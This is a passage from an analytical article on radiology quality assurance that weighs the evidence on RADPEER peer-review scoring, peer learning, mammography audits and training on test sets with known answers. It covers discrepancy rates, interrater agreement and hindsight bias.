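It's unlikely that reports became five times worse in a few months. But the new tool changed several things at once, so the study can't show how much of the increase came from hiding names and how much from random selection or convenience. The 14 radiologists in sections that didn't adopt the tool reported no significant discrepancies in either period, which is hard to believe unless they reviewed very few reports.

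Other programmes have used other methods:

- In a chest section at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, radiologists graded one another's reports on a RADPEER-like scale for six years. The tally comes from an editorial by Ronald Eisenberg, *Peer Review*.
- At Massachusetts General Hospital, groups of radiologists met regularly to review randomly selected scans and recorded a consensus on whether each report was acceptable. Radiology Business' *COGR peer review* describes this method, which Alkasab, Harvey and colleagues (2014), in *Consensus-Oriented Group Peer Review*, had introduced as an alternative to software such as RADPEER.
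- In O'Keeffe's pilot, at outpatient clinics in Edmonton, software randomly assigned old reports to ten radiologists while they were working on new scans of the same patients.
- Jason Itri and colleagues analysed a year of random reviews of ten abdominal radiologists' work, as Radiology Business' *Why radiologists should think twice about RADPEER and consider nonrandom peer review* reports.

| Programme | Reports reviewed | Any discrepancy | Serious discrepancy |
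|---|---|---|---|
| Boston chest section | 9,441 | about 7% | 2.6% |
| Group consensus | 11,222 | 2.7% | not separated |
| Edmonton pilot | 1,705 | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| Abdominal section, random reviews | nearly 1,700 | about 3% | none |

The programmes defined "serious" differently and reviewed different kinds of scan, so method doesn't explain the spread on its own. Nagy and Lau found clinically significant errors in 3% of the cases their department selected for daily review, which is higher than the rate the Edmonton radiologists recorded for discrepancies of every kind.

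The zero in the last row looks especially doubtful. If the reviewers' grades were accurate, finding no serious discrepancy in 1,700 random reports would suggest a true rate below about 0.2%. Brady cites an average error rate of 3–5% in day-to-day radiology, and it would be surprising if so few of those errors were serious.

Unfinished reviews are another problem. The Edmonton software assigned 2,241 reviews, and the radiologists completed 1,705 (76%). One radiologist completed only 75 of 288. Some reviews were left unfinished for innocent reasons, such as images missing from the archive. But if radiologists also put off the complicated cases, the recorded discrepancy rate would be too low. If one in twenty of the unreviewed reports had contained a discrepancy, the rate for all assigned reports would have been 1.7%, more than double the recorded 0.7%.

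### A sample of errors or a list of them

We can roughly estimate from Eisenberg's editorial how many errors peer review fails to record. Reviewers in the Boston chest section fully agreed with 92.8% of the reports they graded. They gave 444 reports a grade of 2, 197 a grade of 3 and 47 a grade of 4. With the 8,757 agreements, that comes to 9,445, four more than the stated total. On average, they found one error of grade 3 or 4 in every 39 reports.

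The section read about 385,000 studies in those six years, so the reviews covered only about 2.5% of its work. If the reviewed reports were typical, the section's radiologists made roughly 10,000 errors of grade 3 or 4, and peer review recorded 244 of them. The record is therefore a very incomplete list of mistakes, but it could still give a reasonable estimate of the section's error rate, though only if the reviewed cases were representative and the grades were right.

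The department also kept a second database, where radiologists and referring doctors could report apparent errors as they found them. It collected 361 discrepancies in the same period. Radiology Business' *While peer-review systems lack efficiency, QA databases can have big impact* quotes Eisenberg comparing the two. Misses he regarded as more objective and potentially serious, such as lung masses, collapsed lungs and bone lesions, made up nearly 60% of the errors in the database but only 16% of the grade 3 and 4 discrepancies from peer review. A third of the peer review discrepancies involved congested blood vessels in the lungs, fluid around the lungs or an enlarged heart, where Eisenberg thinks opinion plays a large part.

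Itri and colleagues found an even bigger contrast. Their random reviews found 44 discrepancies, all minor. When radiologists in the same department instead submitted cases they knew contained errors, they collected 190 in a year, of which 94 were significant and 36 were major.

Departments that want material for teaching should therefore ask people to submit the errors they notice. These submissions can't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many similar errors went unnoticed or how many reports people checked without finding one. A rise in submissions could mean that radiologists are making more mistakes or that they have become more willing to admit them.

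### Would another colleague give the same grade?

Leila Bender and colleagues at the University of Washington tested the scale itself in *Interrater agreement in the evaluation of discrepant imaging findings* (2012). They took 25 cases from their department's quality database, all already flagged as discrepant, and removed the patients' and radiologists' names. They gave 21 specialists the images and a description of each discrepancy, so the specialists only had to grade the cases.

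Agreement was poor, with a kappa of 0.11 for the four grades, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa was still only 0.20 when the researchers merged grades 1 and 2 into one group and grades 3 and 4 into another. If two graders each put half of the cases in the serious group, they would agree on 50% of cases by chance, and a kappa of 0.20 would mean that they agreed on 60%.

In 20 of the 25 cases, the specialists disagreed about whether there was a discrepancy at all. Bender and colleagues concluded that the ratings were unreliable and subjective. According to Godt, in *AJR*, they also questioned the value of RADPEER for comparing doctors or departments. In Britain, Mucci and colleagues (2013) also found poor agreement among radiologists who scored cases at discrepancy meetings.

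These were disputed cases. Radiologists would surely agree more often about randomly chosen reports, most of which contain nothing to dispute, but a radiologist's error rate consists of the disputed cases. A committee can help by settling the final grade. In the Edmonton pilot, a quality committee reviewed all ten reports graded 3 or 4 and decided that every one contained an error. It did nothing about errors that a lenient colleague had graded 1.

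Reviewers also differ a lot in how readily they criticise. O'Keeffe and colleagues cite examples from a single institution where the share of 2s ranged from 0% for one radiologist to 7.3% for another. They suggest that individual scoring habits may explain such differences. If so, a radiologist's recorded error rate depends partly on who reads their patients' next scans.

### Knowing how the case turned out

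RADPEER reviewers grade the old report with the new scan in front of them. If a shadow in the lung has doubled in size since last year, they know that it mattered and where to look for it. This makes them prone to hindsight bias, which Brady defines as the tendency to believe wrongly, after learning an outcome, that one would have predicted it.

In Harvey's *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable Breast-Carcinoma* (1993), the study of old mammograms that Brady cites, reviewers saw signs of cancer in 41% of cases before they knew the outcome and in 75% once they knew it. Knowing the outcome therefore added 34 apparent misses per 100 women, nearly half of the total.

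Some of those 34 signs were probably real, and anyone could see them once they knew where to look, but the original reader didn't know. A fair test of that reader is whether a competent colleague in the same position would have noticed the sign and acted on it. AuntMinnie's *Misses on mammo range from typical to nonspecific findings* describes another large review, in which an expert compared earlier and later mammograms from 493 women with breast cancer and judged that 286 of the cancers (58%) were visible in retrospect. A visible sign doesn't always justify a recall, because harmless changes in the breast can look much the same.

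Hindsight bias is a particular problem for RADPEER because the difference between a 2 and a 3 is how easy the finding was to miss, which is the judgement that knowing the answer distorts most. One of the ACR's examples of a 2b is an early lung cancer that shows up on a chest CT scan "in retrospect". A reviewer who has seen the cancer and called it a discrepancy has to judge how hard it would have been to see without knowing it was there.

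Hindsight bias makes a record look worse, reluctance to criticise makes it look better, and there is no reason to expect the two to cancel out. Reviewers could avoid hindsight bias by reading the old scan before opening the new one, but that would mean a full second reading, and RADPEER is attractive because it adds so little work.

### Six discrepancies in 200 reviews

Even if every grade were honest and correct, one radiologist's score would still depend heavily on luck. Suppose colleagues review 200 randomly chosen reports by one reader and find discrepancies in six, or 3%. The 95% confidence interval for that reader's true rate runs from about 1% to 6.5%. A reader with a true rate near the bottom of that range would have six or more discrepancies in only about one sample in 40, and a reader near the top would have six or fewer about as rarely. Any rate in between fits the result reasonably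 well.

Now suppose a department has 20 radiologists, each with a true discrepancy rate of exactly 3%, and reviews 200 reports from each. By chance alone, about one of them would probably have two discrepancies or fewer, and one or two would probably have ten or more. The manager would see rates ranging from 1% to 5% even though all 20 are equally good, so ranking them would be pointless. Larger samples would narrow the range, but at the pace of the Boston chest section, reviewing even 200 reports for each full-time radiologist would take about six months.

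Eisenberg describes another source of unfairness. Several times, a random review in his department found that a radiologist had missed an important abnormality that other members of the section had also missed on earlier scans. The radiologist whose report was reviewed got the bad grade, while the others' error rates stayed the same.

### The case for keeping scores

Scoring can still reveal a very poor reader, even in a sample of 200. Someone with a true discrepancy rate of 10% would have at least 12 discrepancies about 98% of the time, while someone at 3% would have that many only about 2% of the time. Finding outliers who need retraining, or who should stop reading, is one of the main justifications for peer review, but it also depends on colleagues being willing to give bad grades. A department that looks only at the overall score may miss a reader who is dangerous at one kind of scan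 but does well on the rest. RADPEER can break down the results by type of scan and part of the body, though each category then contains fewer cases.

Scores can also protect a radiologist whom a regulator is investigating, because an error rate similar to that of colleagues often counts as a sign of satisfactory work. But because the interval is wide, a reader who is twice as error-prone as the average can still get an ordinary score.

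O'Keeffe and colleagues argue that widespread peer review could show the public and governments that radiologists are committed to high standards. Patients can reasonably expect a profession to check its own work, and a department that checks a few reports in every hundred does more than one that checks none. But agreement rates of 99% may mislead patients who take them to mean that 99% of reports are correct.

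The most common reason for using RADPEER is to meet accreditation requirements, which 92% named in the 2018 survey, compared with 76% who named patient safety and quality of care. American hospitals and imaging centres have to show that they evaluate their doctors, but they no longer need scores to do so, according to the ACR's *Peer Learning FAQs*. The ACR accepts peer learning as an alternative for its own accreditation. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, requires regular evaluation with measurements for each doctor, but these don't have to be peer review scores.

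The ACR now plans to offer both approaches in one product, RADPEER QI, which is due to replace RADPEER in the summer of 2026. According to the ACR's *RADPEER* page, the new version keeps the existing peer review workflow and adds ways to record learning opportunities, organise case conferences and appoint someone to lead the learning. A radiologist who comes across an instructive miss could then bring it to a meeting, whether or not it turned up in a routine review.

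Putting scores and learning in the same system could also make radiologists warier of submitting cases. The ACR's rules for peer learning require departments to keep submitted cases out of any evaluation of individual doctors, and departments that run both schemes must clearly separate them. Radiologists will have to trust that separation before they submit their own mistakes or a friend's. None of the new features the ACR lists would hide the first reader's name or the later scan from a reviewer, so politeness and hindsight could still bias the scores.

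## Do radiologists read better after discrepancy meetings and audits?

Trainees probably do read better after discrepancy meetings, at least on the kinds of case the meetings cover. There is little evidence either way for experienced radiologists, because most evaluations of discrepancy meetings have measured attendance and satisfaction rather than mistakes. Audits can change how many women a radiologist recalls for further tests, but it is much less clear that they make anyone better at telling cancers from healthy breasts.

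### Thirty-one missed injuries

The most encouraging study is *Using focused missed-case conferences to reduce discrepancies in musculoskeletal studies* (2011), by Jason Itri and colleagues. At the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania, residents (doctors training in radiology) and fellows (qualified radiologists training in a specialty) read X-rays while on call. Itri's team reviewed a year of major discrepancies in those readings and picked out 31 common and important bone and joint injuries that the residents or fellows had missed or misread. The team presented these cases at conferences from July to October 2009. Only residents attended, so the fellows serve as a rough comparison group.

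| | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Residents: major discrepancies on the 31 injuries | 55 | 18 |
| Fellows: major discrepancies on the 31 injuries | 25 | 21 |
| Residents: major discrepancy rate, all bone and joint X-rays | 1.19% | 0.87% |
| Fellows: major discrepancy rate, all bone and joint X-rays | 1.55% | 1.46% |

The residents' discrepancies on these injuries fell by two-thirds. A lighter workload doesn't explain the drop, because AuntMinnie's *Missed-case conferences improve patient care* (2011) reports almost the same number of X-rays for both years, 5,326 and 5,272. Unlike a satisfaction survey, the discrepancy figures measure how doctors read new patients' X-rays.

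Luck could explain part of the fall. Itri's group chose the 31 injuries because people had missed them that year, and anything chosen because it went unusually badly one year tends to go better the next. The fellows' results provide a partial check, since their misses also helped put injuries on the list, yet their count barely moved. But residents made 55 of the 80 original discrepancies, so the list probably reflected their bad luck more than the fellows'. Still, luck is unlikely to account for the whole two-thirds fall.

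The doctors also changed. Residents move up a year every summer and fellowships usually last a year, so many of the doctors on call in the second year had probably not made the original mistakes. The study therefore compares two years of a training programme and can't measure how much any one doctor improved.

The residents seem to have learned something fairly specific. Their discrepancy rate fell by about a quarter for all bone and joint X-rays, but by much more for the 31 injuries discussed. That is roughly what one would expect if they had learned what those injuries look like and not much else. Common injuries are worth learning, but a department shouldn't assume that a meeting about wrist fractures will help anyone read a chest X-ray.

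Residents could also have missed fewer injuries by suspecting more of them. The count for the 31 injuries would not reveal extra false alarms. The overall rate of major discrepancies might reveal them, if the hospital counted false alarms as major discrepancies. That rate also fell, which is mildly reassuring. Itri's group followed the results for twelve months. It is unclear how long such gains last, and a 2015 National Academies workshop on mammography listed the question among its research needs.

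### What peer learning programmes have counted

For experienced radiologists, the nearest equivalent to these conferences is peer learning. At Kaiser Permanente in Colorado, Sharpe, Huffman and colleagues (2018) replaced scored peer review with peer learning and compared the two. Their results, in *Implementation of a Peer Learning Program Replacing Score-Based Peer Review*, look impressive:

- The number of radiologists taking part each month rose from 5.0 to 35.2.
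- Submissions rose from 3 discrepancies a month to 36 "learning opportunities".
- The programme sent 352 learning opportunities a month to individual radiologists, up from 18.
- Improvement projects rose from 5 to 61.

The radiologists also thought that peer learning achieved its goals better than scoring had. But none of these outcomes measures how accurately they read. A department that collects twelve times as many cases has more to learn from, but its radiologists may still keep making the same mistakes. The 61 improvement projects are perhaps the most promising result, though a project can prevent errors without making anyone a better reader, for instance by changing how technicians take an X-ray.

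*Peer learning in emergency radiology* (2022) describes a similar programme, in which radiologists met by video to discuss 5 to 15 cases at a time. In 46% of the cases, a radiologist had failed to see something, and 17% were "great calls", where a colleague had got a hard case right. Survey scores improved over six months, and all the participants preferred peer learning to peer review. The abstract also says that error detection was better than under peer review. In context this seems to mean that the programme uncovered more of the radiologists' errors, not that they made fewer.

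The cheapest programme is the hardest to evaluate. *Peer learning on a shoe string* (Haas, Mogel and Attaya, 2020) describes a monthly lunchtime video meeting for 24 radiologists in California's Central Valley, which costs about $3,300 a year. Anyone can show a case, with the names hidden. After 21 months, 10 of 22 radiologists answered a survey, and most said they enjoyed the meetings, learned from other people's misses and could apply the lessons in their daily work. Haas and colleagues acknowledge that people who like the meetings were probably more likely to answer.

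Nobody at these meetings recorded which cases came up, so there was no way to check later whether similar errors had become rarer. The original readers also weren't told which cases were theirs, so a radiologist could sit through a discussion of their own miss and think it was somebody else's. Haas and colleagues believe this anonymity helped create trust, and it probably did, but it removed the most direct kind of feedback.

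Larger programmes also lack an independent test of whether radiologists read better. ARRS's *Electronic Peer Learning Tool Shown to Outperform Traditional Peer Review* (2018) reports a comparison at a hospital that performs more than 620,000 examinations a year, where researchers judged the new tool by the quality of the peer learning. In 2023, a large academic department reviewed its nearly 20 years of peer learning, during which it had tracked submitted cases, how the meetings worked and what helped radiologists engage with them.

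All this can reasonably be defended, because people can't learn from a meeting they don't attend, and in most of radiology it's very hard to find out who was right. But advocates of peer learning should hold it to the standard they applied to scored review. Larson, Broder and colleagues (2020), in *Transitioning From Peer Review to Peer Learning*, object that nearly 20 years of scored review had not shown a meaningful effect on radiologists' performance. So far, much the same is true of peer learning. Itri's method of counting later errors on the topics discussed doesn't require perfect knowledge of who was right, and departments could use it with experienced radiologists as well as trainees.

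### A randomized trial of personal statistics

Outcome audits should be easier to test, because screening programmes already record what happened to each woman. American radiologists recall more women than radiologists in many other countries. In *Impact of an Educational Intervention Designed to Reduce Unnecessary Recall*, Carney, Abraham and colleagues (2012) tested whether these radiologists would recall fewer women if they saw their own figures. The researchers built a web programme and randomly assigned radiologists to take it immediately or after a delay.

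The programme took about an hour and had three parts. The first showed each radiologist their own sensitivity, specificity, recall rate, positive predictive value and cancer detection rate, next to national benchmarks and their peers' figures. The second showed how rare cancer was among their own patients. The third dealt with fear of malpractice lawsuits, which earlier research had linked to higher recall rates. Radiologists could then write down goals for changing their practice.

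The programme didn't lower recall. The main comparison was between 22 radiologists who completed it early and 9 who completed it later. In the nine months after the early group finished, their odds of recalling a woman were 12% higher than the later group's, relative to the period before the trial (odds ratio 1.12, 95% confidence interval 1.00 to 1.27). In the following period the odds ratio was 1.10 (0.96 to 1.25). The programme had no effect even on radiologists who had set themselves realistic goals.

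Taken at face value, the second interval rules out a drop of more than 4% in the odds of recall, but the trial was too weak to support that much confidence. Of 196 eligible radiologists, 74 agreed to take part and 41 finished the programme. Among the 54 with usable data, 70% of the early group finished, compared with 43% of the delayed group. Comparing the finishers therefore loses some of the benefit of random assignment, since those who finished in one group may differ from those who finished in the other. The statistical model also seems to have allowed for radiologists' different starting points but not for their changing differently over time, which would make the intervals too narrow.

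The unadjusted figures show the opposite. Recall fell from 11.2% to 10.4% in the early group and rose from 8.7% to 9.2% in the delayed group. Carney and colleagues attribute the difference to their adjustment for individual radiologists. The groups started 2.5 percentage points apart, so they would tend to move closer together by chance alone. The fairest conclusion is that an hour with their own statistics had no large, obvious effect on radiologists' recall.

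Even a fall in recall would not have shown that the radiologists were reading better, because the trial did not report whether sensitivity changed.

Observational evidence on feedback is also limited. *Association between Radiologists' Experience and Accuracy in Interpreting Screening Mammograms* compares 21 radiologists who routinely read mammograms. Those who received feedback had higher specificity (odds ratio 1.37) and about the same sensitivity (odds ratio 0.98). But the interval for sensitivity ran from 0.43 to 2.27, so a large difference in either direction is possible. Radiologists who seek out their results may also be more careful to begin with.

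### Did Kaiser's radiologists learn, or did Kaiser change its radiologists?

Long before it adopted peer learning, Kaiser Permanente in Colorado ran the best-known American experiment in tracking radiologists' misses. Kim Adcock became head of radiology there in 1995 and began counting the breast cancers that each doctor missed. By 2002 the team was missing a third fewer, according to California Healthline's *New York Times Examines Practice of ‘Keeping Score’ of Breast Cancer Cases*. That matches the reported rise in sensitivity from 70% to 80%, which means the share of cancers missed fell from 30% to 20%.

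Adcock published his own account in 2004. According to Carney and colleagues' summary of it, the team found more cancers, and found them earlier, without recalling more women. If so, the department became better at telling cancers from healthy breasts.

But a department can improve without any of its radiologists improving. According to California Healthline, Adcock dismissed several doctors for missing too many cancers and moved others to different work because they were reading too few mammograms to keep their skills up. Suppose readers who catch 80% of cancers read two-thirds of a department's mammograms, and readers who catch 50% read the rest. The department catches 70%. If the manager gives all the work to the better readers, the department catches 80%. These proportions are invented, but they show that selection alone could produce a gain as large as Kaiser's.

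Adcock had some reason to suspect that there were weak readers to remove. Michael Moss's *New York Times* report, which *Advertising Failure* reproduces, says that the new chief was already hearing whispers of problems with the staff. Its headline was "Mammogram Team Learns From Its Errors", but the team's membership had changed since the errors were made.

Carney and colleagues also mention that when a radiologist's figures fell short, Kaiser could have a colleague give second opinions until the figures improved. Like double reading, this would have caught some cancers directly. So at least three things could have raised sensitivity: better readers replacing worse ones, colleagues correcting individual cases, and radiologists learning from their results. To separate these effects, we would need the figures for the radiologists who stayed, reading alone, before and after they started receiving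 feedback. Even then, the radiologists who stayed would be those whose early results looked good, partly by luck, which would tend to hide any improvement.

Mammography was also improving elsewhere. Laura Ichikawa and colleagues studied 2.5 million screening mammograms from six American registries between 1996 and 2004 and found that sensitivity rose from 71.4% to 83.8% while recall rose from 6.7% to 8.6%, as Fierce Healthcare reported. AuntMinnie's *Screening mammography sensitivity is improving, study shows* adds that a standard measure of discrimination rose from 0.869 to 0.891 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Kaiser's ten-point gain was no larger than the registries' gain over roughly the same years, so some of it would probably have happened anyway. But Kaiser apparently achieved it without extra recalls, so Adcock's methods may well have added something.

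It hardly matters to patients which mechanism worked, because identifying dangerous readers and stopping them from reading is useful in itself. But anyone who copies the programme without dismissing people may leave out the part that worked.

### Following up one's own recalls

Radiologists can also get feedback without an annual audit by doing the further tests on women they recalled, which lets them see whether a shadow on the mammogram was a tumour. In *Effect of Radiologists’ Diagnostic Work-up Volume on Interpretive Performance*, Buist, Anderson and Smith (2014) used 651,671 mammograms read by 96 American radiologists to test whether doing this work is associated with better screening.

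| Own recalls followed up each year | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 or fewer | 81.1% | 6.7% | 2.4 |
| More than 50 | 87.0% | 10.3% | 2.4 |

Radiologists who followed up more of their own recalls caught more cancers and raised more false alarms, in almost exactly the proportions one would expect from a lower recall threshold. Buist and colleagues conclude that following up recalls may improve radiologists' screening, but the last column, calculated from the other two, doesn't support that, at least if improvement means better discrimination.

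Radiologists' reading habits may also affect how much follow-up work they do, rather than the other way round. Someone who recalls 10% of women has more recalls to follow up than someone who reads the same number of mammograms but recalls 7%. Buist's team linked each year's follow-up work to the next year's accuracy, but that doesn't rule this out, because a radiologist who recalls readily one year will probably do so the next. The radiologists with the most follow-up work were also more likely to have completed a fellowship and to spend much of their time on breast imaging.

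Radiologists who follow up their own recalls learn how many were false alarms, but nothing about the cancers in women they did not recall. This might make them more reluctant to recall. The radiologists with feedback in the smaller study seemed more reluctant, but Buist's figures suggest the opposite, and neither study can show that feedback caused the difference.

### Four rounds of Dutch audits

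The Dutch screening programme combines statistics with face-to-face discussion. Every three years, a team of auditors visits each unit where radiologists read mammograms. *From training to audit* (Geertse, 2026) evaluates four rounds of these visits between 1996 and 2013, covering about 8 million screens.

The auditors first compare the unit's recall and detection rates with targets and national averages. They judge the unit as a group and don't score individuals. Then two experienced radiologists from the audit team review old mammograms from women who later had an interval cancer, and from women whose cancer had reached an advanced stage by the time screening found it. They know that each woman had cancer but not where it was. They class each mammogram as showing nothing, a minimal sign that didn't justify recall, or a cancer that the unit should have caught. The unit's radiologists attend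 and can argue. Since 2010, the auditors have also reviewed 40 consecutive recalls at each unit. They give feedback the same day and write a report with recommendations.

| Audit round | Recall rate | Cancers found per 1,000 | Sensitivity | Interval cancers judged missed | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1996–2000 | 0.66% | 3.3 | 64.5% | 28.4% | 3.1 |
| 2001–2005 | 1.07% | 4.5 | 68.7% | 21.9% | 3.0 |
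| 2003–2007 | 1.22% | 4.8 | 70.5% | 24.5% | 3.0 |
| 2010–2013 | 1.58% | 5.4 | 71.6% | 25.8% | 2.9 |

These figures are for women who had been screened before, and each row describes screening in the years leading up to the audits. Dutch units found 2.1 more cancers per 1,000 women in the last round than in the first. They also recalled 9.2 more women per 1,000, or about 4.4 extra recalls for each extra cancer. One of those recalls found the cancer, so between three and four were false alarms. Many people would think finding another cancer was well worth that many false alarms, but the number was rising. There were about 3.4 extra recalls per extra cancer between the first two rounds and about 6 between the last two.

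The audit team had advised every unit to lower its threshold for recall. Dutch recall rates were among the lowest in the world, and other researchers had argued that they were too low. Geertse credits the team's advice with contributing to the rise in recall. So the audits may well have steered readers towards a better balance of misses and false alarms.

Whether the readers also became better at recognising cancer is a separate matter, and d′ gives no sign of it. In the first round, units recalled 6.6 women per 1,000, of whom 3.3 had cancer. The other 3.3 were false alarms, or 0.33% of the women without cancer. In the last round there were 10.4 false alarms per 1,000, or about 1.05%. The calculation is then:

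- first round: z(64.5%) − z(0.33%) = 0.37 + 2.72 = 3.1
- last round: z(71.6%) − z(1.05%) = 0.57 + 2.31 = 2.9

The fall in d′ does not show that Dutch radiologists got worse. The formula assumes that cancers vary as much as healthy breasts do in how suspicious they look. Cancers probably vary more, since some are obvious and others invisible. If so, d′ falls as readers lower their threshold, even if they have lost no skill. The calculation also treats the two readers and any arbitrator as a single reader, and it counts a cancer as missed only if it was found within two years. The sensitivity figures come from national data for roughly matching years, while the recall and detection rates come from the audited units. This mismatch makes little difference, since d′ falls from about 3.05 to 2.9 when all the figures are national.

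The interval cancer rate supports the same conclusion. Nationally, it stayed at about 2 per 1,000 women (1.9 in the earliest period and 2.1 in the latest). Sensitivity rose because screening found more cancers, not because fewer surfaced between screens. Cancer may have become more common, in which case the flat rate hides some improvement. The programme also began inviting women aged 70 to 74 in 1998, and older women have more cancers. Alternatively, many of the extra cancers may have been slow-growing ones that would not have caused symptoms within two years. The share of ductal carcinoma in situ rose from 11.7% to 16.4%, which fits that explanation, but most of the extra cancers were invasive.

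The auditors' reviews showed no trend either. From the first round to the last, they judged that the units had missed about a quarter of the interval cancers and about a quarter of the advanced cancers they reviewed. This unchanged share could hide better reading, because auditors who spend years telling people to recall more women may start to call subtler signs "missed". The auditors also knew that every case was a cancer, and Geertse accepts that hindsight makes such classifications unreliable as a measure of performance.

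Other changes make it impossible to isolate the effect of the audits, whether good or bad. Between the third and fourth rounds, the programme replaced film with digital images, which show tiny calcium deposits more clearly. The second reader also stopped seeing the first reader's verdict, and two views of each breast became standard where there had often been one. There was no comparison group of unaudited units. Geertse concludes that the audits may have contributed to better results but that nobody can isolate their effect.

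The fourth round of audits does suggest that the units had something to learn. Auditors reviewed 701 recent recalls and said they would not have recalled 119 of the women (17%), none of whom turned out to have cancer in the following year. The auditors could apparently have avoided one recall in six without missing any of the cancers that the units had found, which would mean they were better at distinguishing women with cancer from those without. But the comparison overstates their advantage, because they knew that every woman had been recalled and didn't have to pick her out from a hundred others. The review of recalls was new in that round, so Geertse had no earlier figures to show whether units made fewer such recalls after discussing them.

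### Why feedback works better elsewhere

The case for audits is fairly strong in other areas of medicine. Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence, published its latest review on the subject, *Audit and feedback*, in 2025. The review covers nearly 300 randomized trials, and its plain-language summary rates the evidence as moderate in quality. The previous version, by Ivers, Jamtvedt and colleagues (2012), found that professionals followed recommended practice more often after audits, with a typical gain of 4.3 percentage points and the middle half of results ranging from 0.5 to 16 points.

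Those gains are mostly in things a doctor can decide to do. A family doctor who learns that she prescribes too many antibiotics already knows how to prescribe fewer. A radiologist who learns that he misses too many cancers can decide to recall more women, as the Dutch readers seem to have done, but he can't decide to see a tumour that looks to him like normal tissue. The Cochrane results are therefore a good reason to expect audits to change readers' thresholds, but a much weaker reason to expect better discrimination.

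Even on the simpler task, the design of the feedback matters. OHRI, the Ottawa research institute where several of the Cochrane reviewers have worked, summarises their findings as advice to give individuals their own figures rather than the team's, choose measures with plenty of room for improvement, involve respected peers, and compare people with the top performers. The Dutch audits involved respected peers but gave results only for the group. Carney's web programme showed individuals their own results once, on a screen, with nobody to discuss them with.

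Feedback can also do harm. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 607 results from experiments on many kinds of task, most of them outside medicine. Feedback improved performance by 0.41 standard deviations on average, but performance fell in more than a third of the results. Some of those falls were presumably due to chance, but Kluger and DeNisi argued that the rest occurred because feedback works less well when it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves.

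A personal error rate draws attention to the radiologist, while a discussion of how to spot a particular fracture keeps attention on the fracture. This may partly explain why Itri's conferences seemed to work and Carney's statistics didn't, but the studies differ in so many other ways that the comparison is weak evidence. Geertse reports that Dutch radiologists find audits stressful, and worries that the emphasis on meeting targets distracts them from learning. She still wants to try individual feedback alongside the group results. That would follow the Cochrane advice, but by Kluger and DeNisi's reasoning it could also make the audits more threatening.

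### Too few misses to learn from

Screening gives radiologists few chances to learn from their mistakes, however good the feedback. American rules require a radiologist to read only 960 mammograms every two years. At that pace, someone who reads only screening mammograms may see two to four women with cancer a year, according to the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Improving Breast Imaging Quality Standards* (2005). A reader who misses a quarter of these cancers will miss one every year or two, and may never find out. In 2005, probably fewer than 5% of American facilities could link their records to a cancer registry, which is the only dependable way to find women who were later diagnosed elsewhere.

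Dutch radiologists must read at least 3,000 mammograms a year. At the national rate, about six of the women screened will have an interval cancer, and the auditors would class only one or two of those cancers as missed. The same reader will raise about 30 false alarms. Even an attentive reader with complete information would therefore learn far more about false alarms than about missed cancers. The information was also incomplete, because from 2004 to 2013 the programme couldn't link its records to the cancer registry. The units had to gather data on interval cancers from hospitals and family doctors, and Geertse estimates that they failed to find about a fifth of the cases.

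Itri's residents were in a much better position. Teaching hospitals routinely have a senior radiologist check what residents report overnight, and *Using a web-based application to enhance resident training and improve performance on-call* (2010) describes software that tracks every report the senior radiologist changes. A resident in such a hospital can find out about a missed fracture within a day or so and review it while the case is fresh. Because injuries are common in emergency work, the resident will probably see a similar one soon.

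A mammogram reader might wait years to see a second example of the same mistake. Teachers can instead collect mammograms of known cancers in advance and have radiologists practise on them, as Geller and colleagues did in a randomized trial in 2014.

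## Does practice on cases with known answers make readers better?

Radiologists who practise on mammograms with known answers usually do better on the next test, but how far the gain carries over to real screening is much less clear. Practice is attractive because cancers are rare in screening. A test set can show a reader about 20 cancers in two hours, while an American radiologist who reads only the legal minimum of screening mammograms would need at least five years to see that many.

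### Building a test set

The organisers of a test set need old mammograms with answers that nobody doubts, and for cancers they rely on biopsies. Proving that a breast was healthy takes longer. For the Australian sets in *Impact of Prior Mammograms on Radiologists and Radiographers' Detection* (2025), at least two experts had to independently judge a mammogram normal, and another mammogram two to four years later also had to be clear.

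The reader decides whether to recall each woman for more tests and clicks on whatever looks suspicious. Experts have marked where each cancer is, because a reader can recall the right woman for the wrong reason. BREAST, the main Australian scheme, issues a new set of 60 cases every year. According to *Radiologist Self-training*, a set takes about two hours, and the reader then gets a summary of the results. Other programmes give the answer after every case.

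Some organisers also score readers against whether experts would have recalled the woman. A healthy breast can contain a shadow that any careful reader ought to follow up, and scoring by biopsy counts that recall as a false alarm, which seems harsh. Scoring by expert opinion counts it as correct, but the score then partly measures how closely the reader agrees with those particular experts.

### A randomized trial with forty teaching cases

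Carney's trial gave radiologists their statistics but no images to practise on. Geller, Bogart and colleagues (2014), in *Educational interventions to improve screening mammography interpretation*, tested practice on images instead. They first had 119 American radiologists each read one of four versions of a test with 109 mammograms. They then chose 40 teaching cases to match the findings that people in these tests commonly missed or misread. Eighteen were cancers, six were harmless findings that a panel of three experts would still have recalled, and 16 needed no recall.

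The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to one of three groups:

- The first group worked through the cases alone on a DVD. The program told them immediately whether each answer was right, showed the mammogram again with any important finding marked, and explained why an expert would or wouldn't recall the woman.
- The second group spent a day with two of the experts. They read the same cases at their own workstations, and after each case the instructor projected the whole group's answers and discussed them.
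- The control group got no course until the trial was over.

All three groups also received reports comparing their test results with those of the experts and their peers. Almost all the radiologists who took a course waited three to nine months before taking the final test. The test had 110 mammograms, 15 of which showed cancer, and none came from the course. In all, 102 radiologists finished.

The table compares each group's improvement with that of the controls. A figure above 1 means that those who took the course improved more, and the brackets give 95% confidence intervals.

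| Odds ratio compared with controls | DVD | Live seminar |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, cancers | 1.28 (0.85–1.92) | 1.22 (0.78–1.90) |
| Sensitivity, cases the experts would recall | 1.34 (1.00–1.81) | 1.24 (0.90–1.72) |
| Specificity, women without cancer | 0.92 (0.77–1.09) | 0.79 (0.65–0.95) |
| Positive predictive value, cancers | 1.81 (1.01–3.23) | 1.11 (0.59–2.09) |

Geller and colleagues conclude that the DVD improved performance. The evidence is mainly a gain in positive predictive value, the share of recalled women who had cancer, and a gain in sensitivity for cases the experts would recall. The same expert panel decided which cases deserved recall and wrote the teaching points, so some of the gain in sensitivity for those cases may come from radiologists learning the panel's preferences. The gain in sensitivity for actual cancers could easily be due to chance.

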